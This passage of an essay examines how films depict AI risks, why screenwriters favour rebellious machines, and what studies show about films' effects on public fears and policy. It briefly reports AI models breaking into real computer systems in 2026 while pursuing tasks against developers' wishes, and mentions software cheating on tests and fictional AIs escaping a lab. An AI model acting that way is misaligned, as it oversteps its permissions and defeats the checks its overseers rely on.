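Chubb and colleagues asked academics which stories about AI they thought nobody was telling. To find participants, they reviewed research on AI and society, listed relevant institutes and universities, and emailed people there who had published on AI. Nobody directly refused, but several didn't reply. The 25 people they interviewed online in the summer of 2020 came from fields including computing, literature and the social sciences, and 16 did not identify as male.

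The scholars thought the most common stories went to extremes. Positive stories made AI the answer to every problem or treated it as a kind of magic. Negative ones were about superintelligence replacing humanity or about threats to a person's safety and livelihood. Their most frequent example was *The Terminator*, followed by HAL. One scholar expected the real future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

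They wanted more stories about ordinary life and work, such as robots that do dull or dangerous jobs, software that runs farms and warehouses, and AI that helps care for old people. Over half mentioned art and creativity. One warned that many accurate stories about AI would be boring.

Most of these missing stories are about benefits, so the interviews contain less about neglected harms than one might expect from the phrase "missing narratives". The clearest exception is social justice. Nearly all the scholars wanted stories that explain bias, and one worried that facial recognition would lead the police to stop and search even more people in communities they already target.

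The scholars also disagreed with Noessel about jobs. Some of them named job loss as a story the public already hears, while he found no such story on screen. Both can be right, because the interviews covered news, marketing and documentaries as well as fiction. People may have read about AI and unemployment often without seeing a memorable drama about it.

Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded opinions about stories rather than studying the stories themselves, and that academics may see the subject differently from the public. Some of the opinions have aged badly. One scholar called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", and more than a quarter thought AI would create jobs rather than replace them.

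One proposed explanation for the gaps is that extreme stories may be typical of a new technology and give way to realistic ones as people get used to it. Another is that some stories may never appear because the people they concern have too little power to get them told. *Eddington* and *Mercy* fit the first, more hopeful explanation, though two films are too few to establish a trend. The lack of a famous story about biased hiring fits the second.

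### Missing stories and unpopular ones

Someone warning about AI can name *Minority Report* for surveillance, *Elysium* for unequal access to AI, or *Her* for falling in love with a chatbot, and many listeners will understand. They can also name *The Winter Soldier* for automated killing on a government's orders, although listeners may think of the superhero first.

There are good stories about job loss, environmental harm and AI systems that fail some groups, but none has become a popular template. They are either little known or remembered for something else.

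Popular fiction seems to have no template for four dangers: biased decisions about ordinary applicants, financial scams that use AI, chatbots that give false answers without any intent to deceive, and diseases designed with AI. An obscure film about any of them may well exist. Scams would probably be the easiest to turn into a popular film, since a phone call using a cloned voice already has a villain and a victim.

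## Why do screenwriters choose some AI risks over others?

A conventional feature film needs a character who wants something, an opponent, a visible conflict, and an ending within about two hours. Hiring software that is slightly unfair to older applicants does not easily provide any of these, although it may affect many people.

Hermann argues that writers use certain kinds of AI, such as humanlike robots and almighty computers, mainly because the dramatic stories they want to tell require them, rather than because AI inspired those stories. James Cameron's account of *The Terminator* fits this. He has said that the film began with a nightmare about a metal skeleton coming out of a fire, and that he then worked out a story around it.

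### What a two-hour film needs

It's hard to build a film about a biased hiring program around a heroine who was probably rejected fairly. Suppose 1,000 people over 50 apply for jobs. A fair program would reject 600 of them, and a biased one rejects the same 600 and another 60. All 660 get the same email, so none of them can tell whether they were wronged. Each has a 1 in 11 chance of being one of the extra 60.

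A robot can be a character with wants of its own. Hermann quotes the film director Willi Kubica, who told a 2019 panel that an AI that learns and adapts is "the perfect thing to have for a story", because characters should learn something. If the robot looks human, an actor can play it. *Ex Machina* only works if viewers understand that Ava is a robot and then stop thinking about it, as the programmer in the film does.

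When several parties share responsibility for a harm, the story has no obvious opponent. If a hero defeats one company in an AI race, the others keep racing, so a writer will be tempted to make one owner especially ruthless or to blame the machine. A machine is convenient because, as Hermann points out, a writer can adapt it completely to the needs of the story and use it as an enemy, a victim or even a hero.

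The conflict also has to be visible. Audiences for science fiction blockbusters expect spectacular destruction, but software that cheats on a test does so in a few lines of code. Noessel calls building things "not very cinegenic" because it is slow and repetitive, and the result often looks wrong until just before the end. Films therefore reduce it to a montage, if they show it at all. Specification gaming is particularly hard to film because the fault usually arises in training, which a montage skips.

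Noessel was less sure why films so rarely show people monitoring AI. He first wrote that he had "no idea", since the formulas of police and courtroom dramas should suit the subject. He later suggested that writers would have to explain both the AI and the monitor, which would slow the story down. But crime series explain unfamiliar forensic tests every week, so his first reaction seems better.

Finally, screenwriters favor risks that can be resolved by the end of the story. Characters can destroy a central computer in minutes, but people might lose control of their institutions over decades, without a decisive battle. Writers can still use slow change as background, as in *WALL-E* and *Alien: Earth*. Successful prevention is even harder to dramatize because the disaster never happens.

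### Machines that stand for something else

Hermann also argues that fictional AI is often a metaphor. The android officer Data in *Star Trek* represents anyone who wants to be accepted as an equal. HAL can represent organisations that blame human error rather than admit their own flaws, and Skynet and Colossus represent the helplessness of individuals under a dictatorship. In Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), a robot boy tries to win back his human mother's love. Hermann reads the film as a modern *Pinocchio* about the fear of abandonment rather than a forecast about robots.

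Stuart Armstrong, who researched AI risk at Oxford and co-founded a company that aims to keep AI under human control, has a similar view. When Empire asked him about a run of films with AI villains, including *Heart of Stone* and *The Creator*, he said that all AI movies get the subject badly wrong, and that they are "made by humans, for humans and, generally speaking, about humans". He criticises the films even though he takes the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously.

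Hermann goes further and says that machines have no intentions, and that the real risks come from governments and companies that use AI to score, manipulate and watch people. That was a common view in 2021, but it looks too narrow after the break-ins of 2026, when models pursued their tasks in ways their developers hadn't wanted. Her explanation for the films, that writers choose rebellious machines because they make good characters, doesn't depend on that view. If that explanation is right, any resemblance between the films and later events is partly luck.

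Luck doesn't fully explain which AI risks screenwriters choose. Alex Garland, who wrote and directed *Ex Machina*, consulted Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics. A film can also be both a metaphor and a warning, and someone watching *Colossus* may well think about dictators as well as computers.

### Films that made systems dramatic

Some successful films about epidemics, finance and institutions have no individual villain, so drama does not always require one. The table shows how three of these films, and one series about AI, meet the usual requirements of drama.

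| Title | Who wants what | Opponent | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contagion* (2011) | Doctors want to stop an epidemic | A virus, and a blogger who promotes a false cure | A vaccine |
| *The Big Short* (2015) | Investors want to profit from a housing crash | Banks that deny the danger | The crash of 2008 |
| *Spotlight* (2015) | Reporters want to expose sexual abuse by priests | Church officials and their lawyers | The newspaper prints the story |
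| *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) | A programmer and a former agent want to prevent violent crimes | Criminals, and later a rival AI | Usually one solved case per episode |

*The Big Short* explains a coordination failure in a single conversation. An employee of a credit rating agency admits that if her agency refused to give the banks the ratings they want, the banks would go to a competitor down the street. The film also has celebrities interrupt the story to explain the finance, as when Margot Robbie explains mortgage bonds from a bubble bath.

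*Spotlight* does the same for a statistical pattern. The reporters start with a few known abusers, then search old church directories for priests listed as on sick leave or between posts. They end up with nearly 90 names, and their editor wants a story about the institution rather than individual priests. A film about biased hiring could work in a similar way, with a lawyer or reporter who compares thousands of decisions.

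The usual requirements of a screenplay make stories about systems harder to write but don't rule them out. The writer needs someone who investigates the system and an event that ends the investigation. *The Big Short* and *Spotlight* took both from real life. Britain has already had a hit television drama of this kind about unreliable software. *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* (2024) is about branch managers whom the Post Office prosecuted because of faulty accounting software. The software wasn't AI, but the drama showed millions of viewers an institution that trusted a computer over the people who ran its branches.

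Gradual disempowerment is harder to dramatize because no newspaper investigation or crash has yet revealed it. A screenwriter can invent such an event, as in *Contagion*, but that film's audience already knew what an epidemic was.

*Person of Interest* had a different advantage in its five-season run. Most episodes gave viewers a crime and a solution, while the writers slowly developed the conflict between the two AI systems in the background. Noessel thinks stories about building AI may need this kind of long format. Even so, the writers still needed actors to represent the two systems, which eventually negotiated through a woman and a small boy.

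### Money, habit and authorship

Studios may simply finance what has sold before. Noessel describes a loop in which producers approve scripts they expect to succeed with audiences, and audiences get their ideas about AI largely from earlier films. Better-informed viewers might reject a plot in which spilled champagne brings a computer to life, but producers have little reason to wait until audiences know more.

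Familiar machines also save time because viewers don't need to be told what a robot with glowing red eyes is likely to do. In 2019, the German Informatics Society asked Germans for the best-known AIs in science fiction. The top answers included the Terminator, R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and KITT, the talking car from *Knight Rider*. Hermann notes that all the top answers had human traits or superhuman abilities.

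Franchises strengthen the habit, since a sequel inherits its danger from the original. Three of the five films from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier (*The Final Reckoning*, *M3GAN 2.0* and *Tron: Ares*) are sequels. But this can't explain why screenwriters chose that danger for the first film in a series. A familiar machine also doesn't guarantee a profit, as *M3GAN 2.0* earned less than a quarter of what *M3GAN* had.

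Studio finance doesn't seem to be the main cause, because stories made without studios are mostly similar. Novelists don't need studios, yet humanlike characters were the largest group in the mostly literary sample that Osawa and colleagues studied. Hermann describes two short films that were meant to inform the public and didn't have to fill cinemas. In *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a child actor plays an AI that tries to talk its way out of a laboratory. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI stories, helped make the film. In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2017), made for *The Guardian*, an actor plays a robot that becomes superintelligent.

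These cases favour the dramatic explanation, although the filmmakers may also have copied what they had seen. Hermann strongly suspects that *Ex Machina* inspired the scenes with the child.

Writers' backgrounds probably affect whose problems are shown on screen, but they are less likely to explain the preference for humanlike machines. Hermann observes that newer series such as *Westworld* and *Humans* cast actors of many ethnic backgrounds as robots, but both are still about conscious machines that want to be free. This is weak evidence, because a series can change its cast without changing its writers.

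### Paying for different stories

Several organisations have tried to change AI stories by paying for new ones. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* that offered up to $100,000 for hopeful and plausible descriptions of 2045. Entrants had to assume that AI with general abilities had existed for at least five years and that there had been no major wars. They wrote a timeline, answered questions and described a day in the life of two people, so their entries didn't need a villain or a plot.

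The contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries. One of its themes was how new forms of government could help people coordinate, a subject that films neglect. According to *FLI podcast series, "Imagine A World"*, this was the topic of the first episode about the eight winning worlds. But few people seem to have heard the results. The Future of Life Institute's episode about the first-place entry has 78 plays on one podcast host, though other services may have added many more.

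Entrants to the Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, had to explain how AI far more capable than people might threaten humanity. The institute received more than 180 entries and awarded the main prize of $20,000 to Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*. In it, television writers have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out why it would be dangerous. The film neatly presents this exposition as an argument between colleagues. In another winner, *The Great Plan*, officials carry out an AI's plan without understanding it, which is closer to gradual disempowerment. The institute published no viewing figures with the results.

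A later contest asked for work that illustrates the key messages of the essay *Keep The Future Human*. Stories written to fit a sponsor's message may be accurate but are unlikely to be surprising.

Technology companies have an interest in less frightening stories about AI. In 2025, Google announced in *A short film program to explore AI on screen* that it would commission films over 18 months with Range Media Partners, a talent management and production company. Google said it wanted stories about emotional and ethical dilemmas. Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that the films were meant to show AI "in a less nightmarish light". According to Gizmodo's *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda*, Google hopes its wider film initiative, 100 Zeros, will improve opinions of its products, especially among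 young people.

The first film, *Sweetwater*, stars Michael Keaton as a man who finds a holographic AI version of his dead mother in his childhood home. It opened with a single screening in New York before a planned festival run, according to Google's *AI on Screen premiere*.

In March 2026, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for optimistic science fiction. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers who portray AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he challenged people to name "one positive movie about technology". *Big Hero 6* and *The Wild Robot* would be fair answers, and about half of the AI characters in Stat Significant's count are friendly. The competition's sponsors included Google, the software company Salesforce and the investment firm ARK Invest, all of which have a financial interest in public enthusiasm for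 technology. Google also used its call for entries to promote Flow, its AI filmmaking tool.

The winner of the Future Vision XPRIZE, announced in September, was *The Gifted*, an AI-made trailer about an 11-year-old boy who recreates his dead mother as an AI from her texts, voice and diary. Mega (2026) reports in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* that it beat more than 2,500 other entries and received a $2.5 million investment towards a feature film, which has not yet been made. The AI spreads through the town's networks and quietly looks after everyone, according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026). The same plot could be used in a darker film about surveillance or the loss of human agency.

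Two programmes that wanted new AI stories both chose one about a simulated dead mother, although the 2001 film *A.I.* had already ended that way. The sponsors influenced the mood of the stories more than the kind of machine in them. The programmes had little reason to ask for films about biased hiring or lost jobs, since the companies wanted hopeful stories and the Future of Life Institute was mainly concerned with superintelligence.

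Sloan Science & Film's *2025 Sloan Student Prize Winners Announced* names *God Makers*, a script by Quinn Spicker about who governs AI, as the winner of its grand jury prize. The script presents the struggle over ChatGPT as a contest between Sam Altman and Helen Toner, a researcher on the OpenAI board that dismissed him. This gives the story a heroine and an opponent, but it could also make a problem of incentives look like a clash of personalities.

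Suzy Shepherd explains in *Seat at the Table* that early drafts of her next short film concentrated on the risks, and she got stuck until she added a sense of wonder. In the finished film, a girl visits her father's AI company and imagines its system as a polite, clever child, so the AI is again portrayed as humanlike. Shepherd now thinks that AI stories, including her own, can be so gloomy that they discourage people from acting. But hopeful visions of the future barely move her, so she wants her next project to try "making prevention sexy".

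## Do AI stories change what the public fears?

Suzy Shepherd worries that gloomy AI stories discourage people from acting. She and the companies that pay for cheerful ones both assume that stories affect what audiences think. Whether they are right depends on what kind of effect they mean.

The simplest effect is that films supply images, so someone who hears about AI pictures a robot with red eyes. Films might also make viewers think an uprising is more likely, or change their priorities so that they worry more about an uprising than about losing their jobs. Or films might make people less afraid by making real warnings sound like fiction, so that people dismiss an expert whose warning resembles a plot.

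| Possible effect | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Supplying images | People mention films without prompting when they talk about AI |
| Changing beliefs about likelihood | People randomly assigned to an AI film give its danger higher odds than people who saw another film |
| Changing priorities | The same viewers also move that danger up a list of problems, ahead of others |
| Making warnings sound like fiction | People find a warning less credible after a reminder of a similar film |

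Random assignment matters because people choose what they watch. If science fiction fans are more afraid of AI, the films may have frightened them, or anxious people may enjoy such films. Experiments that assign people to watch a film about AI are rare, so the evidence is much better for images than for the other three effects.

### The case against fictional evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that such stories are a bad place to start, even for people who know they are fiction.

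Unlike a forecaster, who can assign probabilities to many outcomes, a storyteller has to pick one. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody whose hero has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% chance of carrying a crowbar. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent developments, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 1 in 1,000. But a title like *The Matrix* makes the whole combination feel like a single possibility.

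People who ask whether *The Matrix* will come true also skip the step that requires the most evidence, which is showing that such a specific scenario is worth considering. Yudkowsky measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. In his illustration, a scenario as specific as the film's needs 98 bits, none of which the film provides, just to be worth considering, and only a few more to be almost certain.

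He thinks people who make this mistake treat the film like a historical case, even though they don't believe it. They cite the nuclear war AI causes in *The Terminator* as they might cite a war in fourteenth-century Italy. The film also determines which questions they ask. They wonder whether humans or machines would win, and forget to ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have.

Yudkowsky is right that a film is no evidence that its events are likely. Rejecting a risk because it sounds like *The Terminator* is a similar mistake, since a film is no evidence against its events either. His claims about psychology are less secure because they rest largely on his own conversations and on research into priming, in which a brief cue changes a later judgement. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several famous priming experiments. Finding out how far films distort people's judgement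 would take interviews and experiments.

### Sixty students in Budapest

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 30 undergraduates at universities in Budapest between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were aged 19 to 23. None was taking a scientific or technical degree or working in IT, and only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

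Each student described the worst and best futures with AI and robots they could imagine, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected to happen. This let Vicsek and Pinter distinguish what students could imagine from what they believed.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand, including one who described a distant bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

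Far fewer believed what they had seen. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so negative.

More than half of the students said a bad future was easier to describe than a good one. Their bad futures had plots, such as a war against robots or a dictatorship of machines, while their good futures were mostly brief and close to the present, with better hospitals and machines that do the washing-up. The few hopeful examples from fiction were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which is simply a story about a good future.

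Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap, meaning that people can describe bad AI futures in detail but good ones only vaguely. They attribute it to popular culture, which offers many plots about disaster and few about success. They think the gap matters politically because people need some picture of a desirable future before they can debate it or work towards it. One remedy they suggest is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

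Films mattered less in the later interviews. Several students in the first group had used nothing more advanced than a digital assistant such as Siri. Many in the second group had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they drew more on that experience. They also talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some found that using a chatbot made the films look exaggerated, but others thought the films had become more plausible.

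The sample is small and can't represent Hungarians, let alone the public elsewhere. The students were young and educated and lived in a capital city, and Vicsek and Pinter note that such people may fear AI less than others. The two groups were also made up of different people, and news coverage of AI changed along with the technology, so chatbots may not be the only reason for the shift. Questions about robots and about life in 50 to 100 years probably also encourage people to think of science fiction.

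The interviews are strong evidence that films supply images, at least for these students, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of hopeful stories causes the imagination gap. Disaster may just be easier to describe, because more happens in a war than in a well-run hospital. An experiment could test whether the shortage matters by giving half the participants a detailed hopeful story and then asking everyone to invent a different good future.

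### Experiments with films and reminders of films

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using popular culture to scare the public. Young and Carpenter (2018), writing for the website Good Authority, describe an experiment that tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They compared reactions to the weapons with and without the "killer robot" label. Before asking about the weapons, they asked half the sample which science fiction hits they had seen. They asked the other half afterwards, so only the first half had the films freshly in mind.

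Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this opposition among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter call the effect on fans strong, but their summary gives no figure for it. In an earlier American survey, Carpenter had also found that the label made no difference and concluded that campaigners were channelling fears people already had.

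This is good evidence against the idea that a scary name creates public opposition. It is weaker evidence about the effect of films, because reading a list of titles isn't the same as watching a film. Also, if decades of *Terminator* films had already made most Americans uneasy about armed robots, one more reminder would change little. Few respondents attributed their fears to science fiction, but people don't always know where a fear came from, as the seven students in Budapest suggest.

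In an experiment, Appel and colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, and this was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves. So a film about a machine can make it more familiar rather than more frightening, though findings from a single film may not apply to AI films in general.

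Fiction can also change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, though not on AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no evidence for the usual complaint that such fiction makes people distrust politics and feel powerless.

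### Stories that bring a risk closer

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared people who watched an AI film with people who didn't. The closest experiments used articles, arguments or stories about other subjects. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared people's views before and after they read briefing packets, one of which contained articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI.

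The best recent evidence that a vivid story can change policy attitudes comes from *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy problem affects them personally. In an experiment with 1,007 Americans, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In another with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. The study didn't look at films or AI risk.

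Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Ashkinaze and colleagues then measured how close the problem felt to participants' own lives and how strongly they supported policies to deal with it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants' answers vary.

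| Personalised story compared with | Felt closeness, science funding | Felt closeness, satellites | Policy support, science funding | Policy support, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 is substantial: it puts the average person who wrote a personalised story ahead of about 71% of those who read the expert's story, compared with only about 56% for a difference of 0.16. So the personalised stories made both problems feel much closer, but they changed policy support substantially in only one case.

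The expert's story is more like a film, because everyone gets the same one. Subtracting one row of the table from the other gives a rough estimate of its effect compared with unrelated writing. It raised felt closeness by about 0.44 and 0.52, but changed policy support by only about −0.06 and 0.13. A fixed story may therefore make a danger feel close without changing what people want done about it. A good film could have a larger effect, though, because it is longer and more moving than a short text.

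The effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the subject. In the science funding experiment, policy support in that group was 0.32 higher after the personalised story than after the expert's story, while the others showed almost no difference. If the same is true of AI, films about it probably affected viewers more in 1984, when few had used anything like it, than they do now.

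Arguments can also change how dangerous people think AI is. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if its development went largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50% to 70%, and the mean rose by six percentage points. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

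Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and their audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Still, the audience's stated beliefs about likelihood changed clearly after about an hour of discussion, and nobody has yet shown such a change for an AI film.

### Do big fears crowd out smaller ones?

Critics of takeover stories often say that these stories distract people from present harms such as discrimination. Evidence that the stories are frightening is not enough to support this claim about priorities, because someone can become more worried about extinction without worrying any less about jobs.

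Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part and saw different accounts of AI's risks, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. Warnings about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about current harms. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes said that people consistently put bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of extinction.

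The experiments are strong evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim, though they tested warnings about real AI rather than stories. A thriller might hold people's attention in a way that a short warning doesn't. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from public debate, where attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether such warnings affect institutions, which have limited money and staff. A regulator that takes on a new subject may have to drop another, even if individual people can worry about both.

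Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners' warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They found that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This agrees with the experiments on personalised stories, in which people felt closer to a problem when the story set it in their own life rather than someone else's.

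### Warnings that sound like films

Films could plausibly make real warnings less believable, but almost no one has tested this. Vicsek and Pinter suggest it based on their interviews with students, who had learned to treat machine uprisings as exaggeration and might treat an accurate warning the same way if it sounded similar. Placing such events a century or two away would also make them seem less urgent.

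In public debate, people sometimes use fiction to belittle warnings about AI. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons dismissed campaigners' fears as products of popular culture. Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results, a phrase that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticises as inappropriate. These examples don't show that listeners believe the warnings any less as a result.

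Researchers could test this directly by showing half the participants a clip from *The Terminator*, then giving everyone the same accurate report of the 2026 break-ins and asking how credible and how urgent it seemed. The clip might make the report seem more alarming to some people and more ridiculous to others. These effects could cancel out in the average, so the researchers would also need to compare how widely the answers varied in each group.

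### What people fear when they have a choice

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about eight common ideas of what AI might do. Those who had heard of AI said which ideas they knew from the media or conversation, how concerned or excited each made them, and how likely they thought it was to come true.

| Idea | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
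|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| AI lets people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
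| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Ideas that more people had heard of were generally thought likely by more people. Across the eight, the correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Repeated stories could explain this by making a danger seem probable, but people may also talk more about things that really are likely, and the question covered news and conversation as well as fiction. The idea about weapons was an exception, because fewer people had heard it than the one about powerful computers, but more thought it likely.

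The idea closest to the *Terminator* plot was that computers would become more powerful than people. It ranked third for concern, behind being replaced and losing human company. Its wording was also much milder than that plot, since someone can expect this without expecting a war.

When Cave and colleagues asked British respondents to describe AI to a friend, only 14 mentioned fiction, far fewer than in Budapest. The questions probably explain most of the difference, since the Budapest participants spent an hour imagining the distant future, which requires a plot, while the British respondents only had to give a short definition. Even so, a quarter of the British descriptions mentioned robots.

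*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Of the respondents, 40% had learned something about AI from films or television shows, nearly as many as from television reports (42%) or social media (45%). But their expectations were mostly about ordinary life, with 53% expecting AI to eliminate more jobs than it created and 52% expecting it to leave them with less privacy. The survey asked about jobs and privacy directly, so it can't show that respondents would have named them first in an open question.

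Fear of extinction is common too. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a British poll in which 36% thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, while 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

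The two polls used different questions in different countries, so they don't show that the fear doubled. The 73% also doesn't mean that extinction is Americans' greatest worry about AI, because the question covered only one danger. Someone who is somewhat concerned about extinction can be much more concerned about their job.

Films are also a poor explanation for any recent rise in public fear of AI, because the share of villains among film AIs has barely changed in seventy years, while the news has changed a great deal. Quinnipiac conducted its poll in the same month that the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and shortly after AI models had broken into real computer systems.

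A Swiss study also points to recent events. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They asked whether organisations should use AI to make various decisions. The share who found such use "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. During the boom, AI's share of Swiss news tripled. The study can't separate the effect of the news from that of using the technology, but either explains a change within 17 months better than films do.

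### Films, experts or the news?

Experts and the public agree on much of what AI will do. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts to rate statements drawn from a list of 71 about the next ten years. The two groups' average likelihood ratings correlated at 0.73, but the public saw more risk and less benefit overall.

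Some of the largest disagreements seem to match what popular films emphasise. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control and make people lonely. The experts thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people, which is not the main subject of any very famous film.

Films may have contributed to these differences, but the survey didn't ask what people watched. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and people who build AI may be more relaxed about it than people who study its dangers. The German public might not look especially alarmed compared with the Delphi panel, whose members specialised in AI governance and risk.

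Machines that turn on people are the main danger in most of the best-known AI films, but the public puts other risks first. They ranked behind bias, misinformation and job loss in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and behind being replaced in the British survey. The public's priorities also differ from the Delphi panel's. Both lists include false information, but the panel's other top risks included competitive dynamics and power centralization, which polls rarely offer as options.

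The public's list is closer to what researchers write about most, including discrimination and loss of privacy. It probably also resembles the news, which reports on layoffs, fakes and unfair software more often than on races between laboratories. Confirming that would require a count of AI news by type of risk, like the one for causes of death. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) argues that research on public attitudes too often treats AI as one thing instead of asking about particular uses. A poll that asks only about "AI" may well pick up the image from the films, because respondents have to decide for themselves what the word means.

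## Do AI stories change what legislators do?

A film that leaves public opinion unchanged could still change policy if a policymaker watches it. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in 1983 and Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* in 2023, and each later signed an order on the danger he had seen on screen. Judging whether the films made a difference requires knowing what officials were already doing, who reported the influence, and what each president would probably have signed without seeing the film.

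### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) describes *WarGames* as a rare example of a film that influenced public policy. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan saw it at Camp David the next night. The following Wednesday, he met advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. Reagan put down his notes, described the plot at length, and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether someone could really break into its most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey reported that "the problem is much worse than you think".

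Fifteen months later, Reagan signed the directive NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting computer systems.

Kaplan's account draws on interviews with participants and documents from Reagan's presidential library, so it is much better evidence than most stories about films and politics. But the government already had a policy to revise, President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. A September 1983 draft of its replacement, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is in the CIA's files. According to its cover note, a member of the National Security Council's staff had set up a small group to rewrite Carter's directive. The group first met on 29 August, less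 than 12 weeks after Reagan's question.

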